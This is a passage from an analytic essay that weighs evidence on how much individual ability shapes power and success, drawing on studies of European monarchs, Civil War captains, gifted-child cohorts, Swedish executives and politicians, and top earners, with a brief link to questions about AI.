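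Nolan also describes a selection effect. Military historians prefer bold attackers to cautious defenders because a great battle makes a better story than years of attrition. They have named an age after Napoleon, who left France defeated, while ignoring or belittling generals who did their job by holding the enemy to a stalemate. Anyone looking for military genius in these books will find generals chosen for their dramatic battles, including some who were unsuccessful.

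Nolan's argument is strongest as a correction to the choice of outcome. Napoleon has one of the best records in history by battles won, but a poor one by what remained of his empire in 1815. Knowing how much ability affects one outcome may be little help in estimating how much it affects the other. But Nolan's examples are also selective, because he chooses famous commanders who won battles and lost wars, and doesn't count how often that happens. Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks in 1866. Napoleon himself ended several wars with decisive victories, and Leggiere writes that Austerlitz "smashed" the coalition against him. Nolan can reply that such wars soon started again, but a general who wins four or five of them in a row has still achieved a great deal.

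Riley takes a position between the two. He calls some of Napoleon's campaigns "little short of masterpieces" but his strategy a failure. He praises the campaigns because their gambles paid off, so his praise is open to the selection-effect objection.

Riley argues that Napoleon lost because he tried to ruin Britain by closing Europe to its trade, occupied Spain and invaded Russia, decisions that had little to do with tactics. Even after Leipzig, he refused Allied terms that would have left him on the throne of a France larger than it had been in 1789. These decisions complicate Nolan's case, because a wiser ruler might have avoided the long wars that no general could win. Better judgment about which wars to fight might have kept the empire, whereas perfect command in battle could have won Napoleon at most five more of Arsht's 43 battles.

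## Natural experiments with rulers and officers

Napoleon reached power by winning battles, so a list of rulers that includes him is partly selected for success. Hereditary monarchs get the position by birth. Carlos II became king of Spain at four, although he did not walk until he was eight. Because birth gives the same office to capable and incapable people, researchers can compare what happened under each. This is a natural experiment, in which chance, rather than merit or choice, decides who gets a position or trait.

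In *History's Masters* (2025), the economists Ottinger and Voigtländer studied European monarchies from about 1000 to 1800. Their data cover 339 reigns in 13 states, including 128 under rulers rated clearly incapable and 123 under rulers rated clearly capable. A collection of great men's biographies would leave out most of the incapable rulers.

Hereditary succession doesn't remove every problem. A prosperous court may educate its heirs better, and historians may call a king able because his country did well. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore used inbreeding as a factor that could change a ruler's ability but should have no other connection with his country's fortunes.

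### Inbreeding as a source of chance

European dynasties married their relatives for centuries. A child whose parents share ancestors is more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene, and inbred children have lower cognitive ability on average. The coefficient of inbreeding is the probability, in percent, that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25 for a child of first cousins, 12.5 for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25 for a child of siblings. Carlos II's parents were uncle and niece, but earlier marriages within the family raised his coefficient to 25.36. Carlos III, who inherited the Spanish throne in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9.

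Statisticians call a variable used like this an instrument. The calculation compares rulers of the same state and has two parts. One is how much worse states did under more inbred rulers, and the other is how much less able those rulers were. Then

effect of ability = effect of inbreeding on the outcome ÷ effect of inbreeding on ability

An extra SD of inbreeding lowered state performance by 0.253 SD and ability by 0.314 SD. Dividing the first number by the second gives 0.8, so one SD of ability raised state performance by 0.8 SD.

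This is correct only if inbreeding harmed states solely by making their rulers less able. Royal families did not know that inbreeding was harmful, and biologists had no correct measure of it until the 1920s. But a king in difficulty might have married a cousin to secure an alliance, and then left a weak state to a highly inbred heir. Ottinger and Voigtländer therefore repeated the calculation using only "hidden" inbreeding, which comes from marriages in generations before the ruler's parents. The effect on state performance was again about 0.8 SD, and the effect on territory was somewhat larger. Hidden inbreeding predicts ability less well, so these estimates are less precise.

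Inbreeding could also have harmed a ruler's health or temperament. Ottinger and Voigtländer checked height, strength, lifespan, number of children and traits such as emotional stability. Only the emotional traits were clearly related to inbreeding, and controlling for them barely changed the main estimate. In a more exploratory calculation, about three-quarters of inbreeding's effect on state performance came through cognitive ability. If the rest was unrelated to ability, the true effect of ability would be about 0.6 SD instead of 0.8.

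### What abler monarchs achieved

The ability ratings come from Frederick Adams Woods, a biology lecturer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who published them in 1913. Woods read reference works and national histories and gave each ruler a plus, a minus or a ± for intellect, leaving moral character aside as far as he could. He described Carlos II as an "imbecile" and Carlos III as "enlightened, efficient, just, and sincere". He also graded the state's performance in each reign on the same scale, including its finances, army, commerce, law and order, and standing abroad.

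Woods graded both the rulers and the results, so Ottinger and Voigtländer added two outcomes that he did not judge. They measured the change in a state's territory during each reign, using maps of its borders every five years, and the change in its urban population. The table gives the effect of a one-SD increase in ability on all three outcomes.

| Outcome | Simple comparison | Estimate using inbreeding | Reigns in second estimate |
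|---|---|---|---|
| State performance | 0.62 SD | 0.8 SD | 238 |
| Territory | 11% | 16% | 209 |
| Urban population | about 10% | 14% | 208 |

The estimates using inbreeding cover fewer reigns because Ottinger and Voigtländer could not trace every ruler's ancestors, and the border maps start only in 1100.

The effect on state performance looks much larger than the other two, partly because the units differ. Changes in territory had an SD of about 41% across reigns, so a gain of 16% is about 0.4 SD. The gain in urban population is about 0.3 SD. The effects on these two outcomes, neither of which depended on Woods's opinion, are therefore at most half as large as the effect on state performance.

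They also show that ability poorly predicts what happens in a single reign. In the simple comparison, ability accounts for only 7% of the variation in territorial change, a correlation of about 0.26, which is close to the 0.3 used earlier to illustrate the linear model. Over many reigns, a state could expect to gain a lot from having able kings, but a historian who knew only how much territory one king had won could say little about his ability.

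Able monarchs fought fewer foreign wars and won a larger share of their battles. Most of the gain in urban population came from acquiring territory that already had towns, and their towns did not grow unusually fast. Ottinger and Voigtländer conclude that these rulers chose their wars well, a kind of judgement Napoleon lacked in Spain and Russia.

Woods may have favored states that had done well enough to be remembered. In the *Supplement to History’s Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer add Poland, Hungary, Bohemia and Bavaria, all of which eventually became parts of larger states. The effect on state performance falls only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.77 SD.

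Territory raises a different problem, since one king's gain may be another's loss. France grew by about 81,000 square kilometres under Charles VII, who ended the Hundred Years' War, and up to 57,000 of that may have come from England under Henry VI. Counting this land as both a French gain and an English loss would treat one war as two pieces of evidence. When Ottinger and Voigtländer removed such gains from the winners' totals, the effect of ability on territory was 18%, slightly larger than before.

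### How far to trust Woods

Woods knew how each reign had turned out, so he may have rated kings as more intelligent when their reigns had gone well. He was also a eugenicist who believed that marriages among successful dynasties produced superior rulers. That belief should have led him to overrate inbred kings, which would make inbreeding look less harmful than it was. Strangely, he entered a minus for ability when a country had no monarch, so the years when Oliver Cromwell ruled England count as government by an incapable ruler. Periods without a monarch affect the simple comparison but not the estimates based on inbreeding.

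Ottinger and Voigtländer had a research assistant regrade the rulers from encyclopedias, without using Woods. The assistant reached a clear verdict on 171 rulers, agreeing with Woods on 98 and giving the opposite grade to 20. The correlation between the two sets of grades was 0.52. When the assistant's grades replaced Woods's for the rulers, the reigns or both, the 0.62 in the simple comparison fell to between 0.40 and 0.46. Some of the original link therefore probably arose because Woods graded both the rulers and their reigns, although the new comparisons also covered fewer reigns. Using encyclopedias doesn't fully solve the problem, because their writers also knew how the reigns had ended.

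The most reliable result doesn't depend on historians' ratings of rulers' ability. An extra standard deviation of inbreeding in a ruler reduced the state's territory by about 5%. To see how often chance would produce such a result, Ottinger and Voigtländer shuffled the inbreeding coefficients among the rulers of each state 1,000 times. Only 2% of the shuffles gave a larger loss of territory than the real data did. For urban population the figure was 10.7%, so that result is less reliable.

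Converting the effect of inbreeding into an effect of ability again depends on Woods's grades. A correlation of about 0.5 between graders suggests that roughly half of the variation in the grades is error. If the error is random, one SD of true ability is about 0.7 (√0.5) times one SD of the grades. The effect of one SD of true ability would then be about 0.57 SD for state performance and 11% for territory. This correction does not remove errors that all the graders share, such as the influence of hindsight.

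### Incapable kings and geniuses

The argument from exceptional people is about unusually high ability, but Ottinger and Voigtländer's study mainly compares rulers impaired by inbreeding with ordinary ones. They found clear harm only among roughly the most inbred third of rulers, those with coefficients above about 3.5. Below that level, differences in inbreeding had no detectable effect. The result does not depend on a few cases like Carlos II, since leaving out everyone with a coefficient of 12.5 or more gives an effect of 0.68 SD on state performance and a larger effect on territory.

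Having unrelated parents spares a child the harm of inbreeding but doesn't make the child a genius. A king who can't follow his ministers' advice may ruin his country, while a king who is cleverer than all his ministers may add little to what they would have done anyway. Differences in ability could therefore matter much more among incapable rulers than among capable ones.

Woods's scale cannot settle this because its top grade, a plus, means only "capable". A sensible administrator and the most brilliant ruler in European history would both get a plus, which is 1.14 SD above the average grade, so no one in the data can score 3 SD above average, let alone 10. One SD on this scale is also smaller than the step from ± to plus, and it does not correspond to 15 IQ points.

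Because the monarchs already had thrones, the study also cannot show whether ability helps people gain power, only what it does for those who hold it. Hereditary succession is useful to researchers because it kept nearly all able subjects off the throne, but for the same reason the estimate cannot show how far a talented person without an army, a treasury or a famous father would rise.

### Monarchs who answered to parliaments

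Some monarchs had much more freedom to act than others. Ottinger and Voigtländer graded the limits on rulers' power in each year on a scale from 1 to 7. They counted a ruler as constrained if the average grade from five to ten years before the reign was above 4. A grade above 4 means that other people or bodies substantially limited the ruler's authority. Measuring constraints before the reign prevents a weak ruler's failures from affecting the grade.

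For unconstrained rulers, a one standard deviation increase in ability raised territory by about 14% and urban population by 16%. For constrained rulers, both effects were slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Before 1600, able monarchs improved their state's performance about as much in England as in Spain and France. That relationship disappeared in England after 1600, as civil war and the Glorious Revolution strengthened Parliament.

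The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that ability mattered in general. Only about 5% of reigns, or roughly 16, count as constrained. With so few cases, inbreeding is a poor instrument for the difference between constrained and unconstrained rulers. Taken literally, the results imply that constrained states gained more territory under more inbred monarchs, which is hard to believe. In the simple comparison, which doesn't use inbreeding as an instrument, ability helped urban population at least as much under constrained rulers as under unconstrained ones.

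A second measure of constraint, with more cases, supports the result. Ottinger and Voigtländer used counts by van Zanden, Buringh and Bosker (2012) of how often each state's parliament met. They found that the effect of ability disappeared where parliament met in about half of the years, a level that about a quarter of reigns reached. This measure is crude because it gives only one figure per century, but its agreement with the first measure makes it less likely that a few unusual reigns produced the finding.

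Since the study mostly compares impaired rulers with ordinary ones, its clearest lesson about parliaments is that they prevented incapable monarchs from doing much damage. A parliament can do this by refusing money for a foolish war, for example. These reigns provide little evidence about whether a parliament could also have restrained someone far cleverer than its members, which is the case that matters for AI.

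### Leaders who died in office

Modern heads of government rarely inherit their positions, so economists have used deaths instead. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used data since the Second World War to compare countries' economic growth before and after a leader died of natural causes or in an accident. Such deaths have little to do with growth, unlike elections and coups, which often happen because the economy is doing badly. If leaders made no difference, growth would not shift more after these deaths than at other times. Growth can rise or fall, since a country may lose a good leader or a bad one.

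In Jones and Olken's data, the changes in growth were especially large when the leader who died was an autocrat. Ottinger and Voigtländer report that such a transition changed growth in autocracies by 2.1 percentage points, or about 0.3 SD, which over five years would leave an economy about 11% larger or smaller. This agrees with the evidence from monarchs, although that evidence comes from different countries and centuries and a different method.

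However, Jones and Olken showed only that leaders differ in their effects, not that intelligence is the reason. They had no separate measure of a leader's quality and inferred it from growth in the years around the death. One dictator may do better than another because he has different economic beliefs, better advisers or less interest in war. The timing of the old leader's death was also random, but the choice of successor was not. A succession struggle could slow an autocracy's growth even if the new ruler were as able as the old one.

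Timothy Besley, Jose Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol came closer to measuring ability in *Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (2011). They extended the data to 1875–2004 and found that growth fell particularly sharply when an educated leader left office for reasons unrelated to the economy. According to Ottinger and Voigtländer, the typical fall in studies of this kind is about as large as the average growth rate, so a country growing at an average pace would almost stop growing. In their own study of six European monarchies, an increase of one standard deviation in a ruler's ability raised annual growth in income per person by about 0.2 percentage points. This effect is much smaller in absolute terms but similar in proportion, since it roughly doubled the slow growth of the period.

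Education has the advantage of being measured independently of a leader's later success. But it also reflects family wealth and connections, and no experiment assigned degrees to politicians at random. A country that chooses an unusually educated leader may also be well governed in other ways. When such a leader dies, regression to the mean makes the successor likely to be less exceptional in many respects, and any of these differences could explain the slower growth.

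### Captains in the American Civil War

A king's influence passes through ministers, generals and tax collectors, whereas a captain in the American Civil War led a company of about 100 men whom he saw every day. Ferrara, Dippel and Heblich (2025), in *Frontline Leadership*, used the records of 2.2 million Union soldiers to estimate how much the choice of captain mattered.

Ferrara and colleagues measure a captain's quality by how well he kept his men from deserting. About 220,000 Union soldiers deserted during the war, but the army executed only 147 of them, so a captain could not rely on fear of punishment. The researchers counted desertions in each of 8,537 companies, week by week, and left out every week with any fighting. They then estimated how far desertions under each captain differed from the number expected given the size of his company, where his men came from, the week of the war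 and the colonel above him. A captain who had fewer desertions than expected got a higher score.

The test was whether these scores predicted desertions in the 19 largest battles. Over the day of the battle and the next two days, desertions rose by 4.3% in companies whose captains scored below the median and by 2.5% in the others. On average, an individual soldier had a 3.9% chance of deserting on the main day of a battle, and having a captain with an above-median score lowered that chance by 1.6 percentage points. If half of the soldiers served under each kind of captain, about 3 in 100 deserted under the higher-scoring captains and nearly 5 in 100 under the others.

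The best evidence that these scores reflect good captains rather than loyal companies is that one captain's score did not predict his successor's. The average company had three or four captains during the war, and if loyal soldiers were responsible for the scores, successive captains of the same company should have had similar ones. The army also did not send its best captains to the companies with the most deserters. But only about 2% of captains moved to another company, so there are few cases of the same man leading two different groups.

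Ferrara and colleagues also used captains' deaths in battle as a natural experiment, since good officers were about as likely to be killed as bad ones. They compared companies that got a better captain after such a death with companies that kept the same one. A captain who scored one standard deviation higher than his predecessor reduced desertions in the next major battle by about 7%. The average improvement was only 0.41 standard deviations, which corresponds to a 3% reduction.

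This comparison is less random than it sounds because it leaves out companies whose new captain was worse. Which captains died may have been random, but Ferrara and colleagues chose which replacements to count, using scores based on desertions in the same company. If a battle had removed the least committed soldiers, desertions would have fallen both in quiet weeks and in the next battle, and the new captain would have got the credit. The researchers tried to account for this by adjusting for earlier deaths and changes in the company's make-up, and the estimate hardly changed.

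On 125 battle maps, regiments with better captains were no farther from the enemy than others, and they lost about 7% more men in battle for each standard deviation of captain quality, so better captains did not keep their men by avoiding danger. These captains were also more likely to be killed, which means that some of the best did not live to become famous. Ferrara and colleagues think they led by example.

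### Practice and talent

The captains' records allow a more direct test of learning than the fighter pilots' did. Ferrara and colleagues divided each captain's service into six-week periods and scored him separately for each one. Captains improved quickly in the first two or three periods and then levelled off. A typical captain had gained about 0.04 SD after eight periods, the average length of service.

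Captains improved very little with experience. When a captain died and his replacement was better, the average improvement was about ten times as large, although leaving out the worse replacements inflates that average. The estimates of learning changed little when Ferrara and colleagues excluded captains who died or were promoted, or when they allowed for the men most likely to desert leaving early. They conclude that inherent ability mattered more than experience.

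The data support the narrower conclusion that differences between captains were large when they took command and did not shrink much with practice during the war. Those differences could still have come from what the men had learned in civilian life. Among 10,742 captains whom the researchers found in the 1860 census, age, wealth, occupation and literacy did not predict who would lead well.

Soldiers elected many of their captains, and the first elections took place before any major battle had shown who could lead. The captains who took command in 1861 were often rich or well connected. They started with lower scores than captains from any other year, and their scores fell later in the war. Captains who started later usually did better, partly because soldiers had learned what to look for and the army had begun to test and train its officers.

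### Ability, rank and vetoes

The army was also poor at recognizing good captains once they had proved themselves, since those who scored higher at holding a company together were not promoted more often. This is a small piece of evidence on whether ability wins power, a question that hereditary monarchy leaves open. The ability does seem to have helped captains later. In 1870, a captain whose score was one SD higher had an occupation with a typical income about 7% higher, although the scores had been unrelated to captains' incomes before the war.

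That ability differs from the cognitive skill in the argument from exceptional people. The census contains no test scores, and literacy is a poor substitute for them. The captains' scores measure something closer to the trust that Patel considers the main source of power. They are therefore evidence about persuasion by people whose orders were hard to enforce. The evidence about intellect comes from the monarchs, who could already give orders.

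In the two studies, ability mattered for monarchs mainly when few people could limit them, but it mattered for captains even though they had little power to compel anyone. This may be because the two groups faced different kinds of limit. A captain who lacked effective punishments could make up for it by being brave, fair and attentive, and nobody in his company could veto his attempts to keep the men together. A strong parliament could refuse a king money or overrule him, however clever he was.

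The size of the effect also depended more on what the office controlled than on the man who held it. A better captain kept perhaps two more men in every hundred from deserting on the day of a battle. A king who was better by one standard deviation added roughly a tenth to his state's territory, because he directed an army and a treasury that others had built.

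## Cohort studies of people tested young

In a cohort study, researchers test a large group of young people and find out decades later what each of them achieved. This provides the test scores that are missing for Union army captains, and the scores are recorded before anyone knows the outcomes, whereas Woods graded monarchs when he already knew how their reigns had ended. The researchers choose people by ability or take everyone born in certain years, rather than choosing people by what they achieved. Their data therefore include able people who never became famous, and show how often people of a given ability succeed.

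Such a study still doesn't separate the effect of ability from the effect of a child's family. Comparing brothers partly separates them, and two of the Swedish studies do this.

### Gifted children

The American psychologist Lewis Terman began the best-known early study in 1921. He chose 1,528 children in the top 1% by IQ and followed them for decades. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two boys who scored too low on his test to join, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, each later won the Nobel Prize in Physics.

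Terman's group was too small to prove that IQ tests can't identify great scientists, although people often tell this story as proof. Suppose that 2 in every million children of that generation won a Nobel Prize, and that all the winners had scored in the top 1%. A child in the top 1% would then have had a 1 in 5,000 chance of winning, and a group of 1,528 such children would have had about a 3 in 4 chance of containing no laureates. The two rejections do show that Terman's cut-off excluded some exceptional people.

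*Mathematically Precocious Youth at Maturity* (2014) illustrates the difficulty of studying rare outcomes with an example from psychiatry. A random sample of 1,000 American children would include only about 10 who later develop schizophrenia. Outstanding scientific work is far rarer, so researchers who want to study it have to start with a group in which it is more likely.

The psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) describe it as a planned 50-year study of more than 6,000 people in five cohorts. Most came from talent searches, which invited seventh and eighth graders who scored in the top few percent on ordinary school tests to take the SAT, an American college entrance exam normally taken at about 17. Nearly all of the top 1% would get close to full marks on a test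 meant for their own age, but the SAT spreads them out. Ability varies widely within this group, since the top 1 in 100 starts at 2.3 SD above average and the top 1 in 10,000 at 3.7 SD.

SMPY's first two cohorts contained 1,650 people in the top 1% in mathematical reasoning. About four decades after they were tested, 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known or Fortune 500 companies, and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations. The 1,650 participants had together obtained 681 patents.

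The children in SMPY's most selective cohort had scored at least 700 out of 800 in mathematics, or at least 630 in the verbal section, before they turned 13. Researchers tracked them for almost 30 years, according to Vanderbilt University (2014), where the study is now based. In *When Lightning Strikes Twice*, Makel, Kell and colleagues (2016) followed up 259 people from a separate talent search at Duke University, all also in the top 1 in 10,000, to see whether other children this able did equally well. They found that 37% had doctorates by age 40, 9% held patents and 7.5% had academic tenure, including 4.3% at research-intensive universities. Many were senior leaders in major organisations. Whether a child was stronger in mathematics or in verbal reasoning also helped predict the kind of career they went on to have.

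The tenure rates don't show how much the top 1 in 10,000 gain over the top 1 in 100, because the Duke group was about ten years younger. A comparison within a single study is safer. *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths* (Wai, Lubinski and Benbow, 2005) found that, among 1,243 boys and 732 girls in the top 1%, differences in scores at 13 predicted doctorates, income, patents and tenure at leading universities 20 years later. This is evidence against the popular idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold, such as an IQ of 120.

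About 2% of American adults have a doctorate, so the rate in the Duke group was nearly twenty times that. In the linear model, a correlation of about 0.45 between ability and academic success would produce that difference. The effect of ability itself is probably smaller, because ambitious parents are more likely to enter a child for a talent search. The searches also led many of the children to move through school faster. Graduate schools admit students partly on tests that resemble the SAT, so high scorers were especially likely to earn doctorates.

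### Swedish chief executives

SMPY tested only children who came forward, whereas Sweden tested almost every man at about 18 because military service was compulsory. The two-day examination included a written test of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding, and an interview in which a psychologist judged qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Each part produced a score from 1 to 9, with a midpoint of 5 and an SD of about two points.

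In *Are CEOs born leaders?* (2018), Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer matched these scores to the later careers of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point from 2004 to 2010, and 148 ran one with more than 10 billion kronor (about $1.3 billion) in assets.

The heads of these large companies were clever, but not exceptionally so. The median executive scored higher than 83% of Swedish men on the written test and higher than 92% in the interview, and was taller than 74%. Fewer than one in five were in the top 5% in cognitive ability. Their average cognitive score was 1.04 SD above the population's, slightly below that of Swedish doctors. Patel's suspicion that height matters more than abstract intelligence is wrong for these executives, although he was thinking of people with much more power.

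Even so, higher ability greatly improved a man's chances. Men who scored 8 or 9 on the written test made up 12% of the population but 38% of large-company chief executives, so about 1 in 2,700 of them held such a post. Among men who scored 6 or below, the figure was about 1 in 21,000. High scorers were nearly eight times as likely to hold the job, but almost none of them did, and even in the top 4% the rate was only about 1 in 2,000. These odds cover seven years, so a man's chance over his whole career would be somewhat better.

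Combining the traits doesn't identify future chief executives either. Adams and colleagues weighted the three traits by how well each predicted becoming a chief executive, which gave 58% to the interview, 31% to the written test and 12% to height. The median large-company chief executive was in the top 5% of men on this combined measure but in the top 0.1% by income. More than 60,000 men scored higher than he did on the combined measure. Large-company chief executives earned about 12 times as much as other men, and the three traits accounted for only about a tenth of the difference.

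Executives' cognitive ability also predicted little about what they did with their companies. Adams and colleagues followed about 1,700 executives who had moved from one company to another, and estimated each man's influence on matters such as investment, debt and profitability. The men's traits explained only 2 or 3% of the differences. Profitability was slightly lower under men of higher cognitive ability, perhaps because companies in trouble look harder for an able replacement. All of the men had already reached the top of a company, and this range restriction also weakens the correlations. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if someone of average ability took over.

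People who argue from exceptional humans often cite founders. In the Swedish data, founders who ran their own family firms scored 0.1 to 0.2 SD lower on the three traits than chief executives of non-family companies. But most of these firms were small, so the comparison doesn't cover the founders of famous companies.

### Politicians and their brothers

In *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues used the same military tests to study Swedish politicians. They had records of more than 200,000 people who stood for a municipal council or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010, including those who lost. The test scores cover only the men born from 1951 to 1980.

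Average cognitive scores rose with each step up in politics. The average man scored 5.1, unsuccessful council candidates 5.6, councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7, about 0.84 SD above average. Scores from the psychologists' interview, which Dal Bó and colleagues call leadership scores, rose in the same order.

Family wealth could lead to both high scores and political careers, so Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their own brothers. The gap in cognitive scores between councillors and their brothers was 70% as large as the gap between councillors and the population, so family background accounts for at most a modest part of councillors' higher scores. Their fathers' incomes were also close to those of the population as a whole, while chief executives, particularly those of large companies, came disproportionately from high-income families.

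Comparing brothers makes it much harder to attribute the link between ability and office to privilege. It doesn't remove every other influence, because one brother may have been healthier or had a better teacher, and either advantage could have raised both his score and his later prospects.

Parties also tended to put more able candidates higher on their lists. Swedish voters mostly choose between parties, so list position largely decides who gets a seat. The pattern was stronger in municipalities where elections were close, which suggests that parties give more weight to ability, or to something correlated with it, when they have more to lose.

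### Top earners

If luck or family connections decide who reaches the top, the highest earners may be no abler than people who earn somewhat less. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, reported that pattern of ability among 59,000 Swedish men. Average cognitive ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at around 1 SD above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than those just below them. The plateau was less pronounced when the researchers ranked jobs by prestige instead of pay.

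According to the University of Amsterdam (2023), their explanation is that luck probably plays a major role, along with the social environment a man was born into. But the plateau concerns how able top earners are, not how much an able person can expect to earn. As with skill in Denrell and Liu's simulation, average ability can level off among top earners even if more ability continues to raise earnings.

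Other researchers soon challenged the plateau. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish military tests and the earnings of 336,000 men at ages 35 to 45. The Finnish results closely matched the Swedish ones for the bottom 90% of earners. Above that, ability in Finland rose faster with earnings. In the top 1% of earners, 29% of the men were in the highest of the nine score groups, while in Sweden that share fell steeply among the top 3%.

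*Steeper at the Top* (Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö, 2024) then found no plateau in either Finland or Norway, using data on more than 350,000 men in each country. The top 1% of earners scored on average 1 SD higher than men with median earnings. Some high scorers earned very little, but hardly any of the lowest scorers were among the top earners.

No one has explained why Sweden is different. Terviö suggests that Sweden may count some business income differently, or that some future top earners there didn't take the test seriously. But he thinks either explanation would have to affect only the top tenth of earners, and he calls the difference a mystery. Adams and colleagues also found that the ability of Swedish chief executives rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of their pay. Until someone resolves this disagreement, the plateau is too uncertain to use as a general rule about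 success.

In *IQ matters more at the very top*, the economist Cowen (2024) drew the opposite lesson from the Finnish and Norwegian data, but average ability can rise more steeply near the top of the earnings ranking even if ability has the same effect throughout. This is because percentile ranks squeeze extreme values together. The step from the 80th to the 90th percentile of earnings is about 0.4 SD, while the step from the 90th percentile to the average of the top 1% is about 1.4 SD. In Finland, men at those three levels were on average at about the 60th, 68th and 80th percentiles of cognitive ability. The linear model with a correlation of 0.43, which assumes a constant effect, predicts 61, 66 and 80.

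The studies' results differ more for men just below the top of the pay distribution than for those at the top. In all three countries, the highest-paid 1% scored roughly 1 SD above the average or the median earner, a score that about one man in six reaches.

The gain in income from greater ability was also moderate. Adams and colleagues found that an extra standard deviation of cognitive ability went with about 10% more income, after controlling for the other two traits and for whether men worked as chief executives or in several well-paid professions. The figure was about 7% between brothers, after also controlling for education. Both figures understate the total benefit because they mostly leave out what men gained by using their ability to enter better-paid occupations.

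### Science and power

Dal Bó and colleagues also compared politicians with other occupations in 2011. The scores below are men's averages on the same scale from 1 to 9. The population averages were about 5.1 for the cognitive score and 5.3 for the leadership score.

| Group | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
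| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Academic political scientists | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |

The political scientists scored higher than the members of parliament on the cognitive test but much lower on leadership. Patel's remark about physicists fits this pattern. The leadership score isn't entirely independent of cognitive ability, though, because the psychologists could see each man's written test result before interviewing him. The two scores correlate at 0.34.

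Average scores don't show which outcome rises faster with ability, because some posts are far rarer than others. The linear model can put the outcomes on one scale. If the 148 heads of large companies were the most successful in business of the 1.27 million men, their average outcome would be 3.9 SD above the mean. Their average cognitive ability was 1.04 SD above the mean, which implies a correlation of 1.04 ÷ 3.9, or about 0.27. The same calculation gives about 0.2 for members of parliament, who hold 349 seats in a country of roughly seven million adults.

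Academic success had a correlation of about 0.45 with cognitive ability in the Duke group, so it rises about twice as fast with ability as power does. Invention seems closer to power. Terviö cites Finnish patent records in which about 7% of men with the highest score in spatial reasoning were inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the median, which would fit a correlation of roughly 0.3. All of these estimates are rough, since they come from different countries and treat each career as a single ranking in which everyone is trying to rise.

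Power also differs from science in that one person's success limits other people's. If every Swede's ability rose by 1 SD, the country would probably produce more patents, but parliament would still have 349 seats. Success in a contest for a fixed number of posts depends on ability relative to one's rivals. A study of such a contest therefore shows how much an advantage over other people helps, but not how much an entire society would gain from being more intelligent.

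### Not seeking power and not gaining it

All of these estimates could understate how much ability helps people who want power. In the data, a mathematician who never applies to run a company looks the same as one who applied and was rejected. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and his colleagues suggested that many of the smartest people may not think the money is worth the pressure and uncertainty of a chief executive's work. If so, the correlation could be low because able people stay away, and an equally able person who did want power might get it much more easily than the low correlation would lead us to expect.

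Adams and colleagues tested this by looking at what the other able men were doing. About 54,000 men with known occupations had a better combination of traits than the median head of a large company. A third of them, about 18,000, were business managers, and 3,610 of those already ran smaller companies. These managers had chosen the kind of career that leads to running a large company, yet only about 1 in 240 did so. Even if nine out of ten didn't want the job, the rest would have odds of only about 1 in 24. In the published paper, the researchers doubt that preferences explain why so few such men reach the top.

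Men with better traits didn't avoid management either. Of those who outscored the median head of a small company on the combined measure, 24% were business managers. Of the smaller group who outscored the median head of a large company, 33% were. However, more than half of the measure's weight comes from the interview, in which outgoing men who took the initiative scored higher. The comparison therefore can't rule out that the cleverest men prefer scientific research to running companies.

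Elections also offer a way to test whether ability matters more among people who seek office, because every candidate has agreed to stand. Councillors scored about 0.2 SD higher on the cognitive test than losing candidates, and about a quarter of the candidates won a seat. In the linear model, this implies a correlation of only about 0.12 between ability and getting elected. Some candidates near the bottom of a list probably stood as a favour to their party and neither expected nor wanted to win. Excluding them could raise or lower the estimate, depending on their ability. But there is no sign in these figures that ability becomes decisive once people seek office.

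Preferences do have some influence on who enters politics. Dal Bó and colleagues found abler politicians at the top of party lists in municipalities where the mayor earned more relative to local people, which suggests that low pay keeps some able people out. They also found that fewer of the ablest people left for politics from occupations in which pay rises quickly with age. But parties with almost no chance of winning a full-time post still attracted councillors who were considerably cleverer than the local average, so many able Swedes evidently want some political influence even when it pays almost nothing.

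In ordinary careers, reluctance to seek power explains only part of the weak link between cognitive ability and power. The candidates and managers who sought it still depended on party members, voters and company boards to choose them. These studies are much weaker evidence about people who seek power without needing to be chosen, as conquerors do. They also don't include anyone far more able than all of their rivals, since the Swedish test puts the whole top 4% in one group and the highest scorers in SMPY were competing with one another as well as with everyone else.

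## Repeated trials with founders and hit songs

Cohort studies compare a test score with a career that happens only once, so they can't show how the same career would have gone with different luck. Founders who start a second company after a successful first one provide some of this evidence. They should succeed more often than other founders if a lasting trait produced their first success, and no more often if luck did.

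The linear model predicts how strong this pattern should be. Suppose that a lasting trait correlates at r with the outcome of each attempt, and that everything else changes at random from one attempt to the next. The outcomes of two attempts by the same person then correlate at only r², because the trait is all they have in common. If r is 0.3, the two outcomes correlate at 0.09. When a quarter of all companies succeed, founders who succeeded before will succeed again 29% of the time, and founders who failed before will succeed 24% of the time. A trait can therefore matter a good deal even if people who succeeded before are only slightly more likely to succeed the next time than people who failed.

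### Founders who tried again

*Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) studied 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies that had raised venture capital, which is money from investors who take a share in young companies. It counted a company as a success if it had sold shares to the public, or filed to do so, by December 2007. Of these founders, 708 had started more than one such company.

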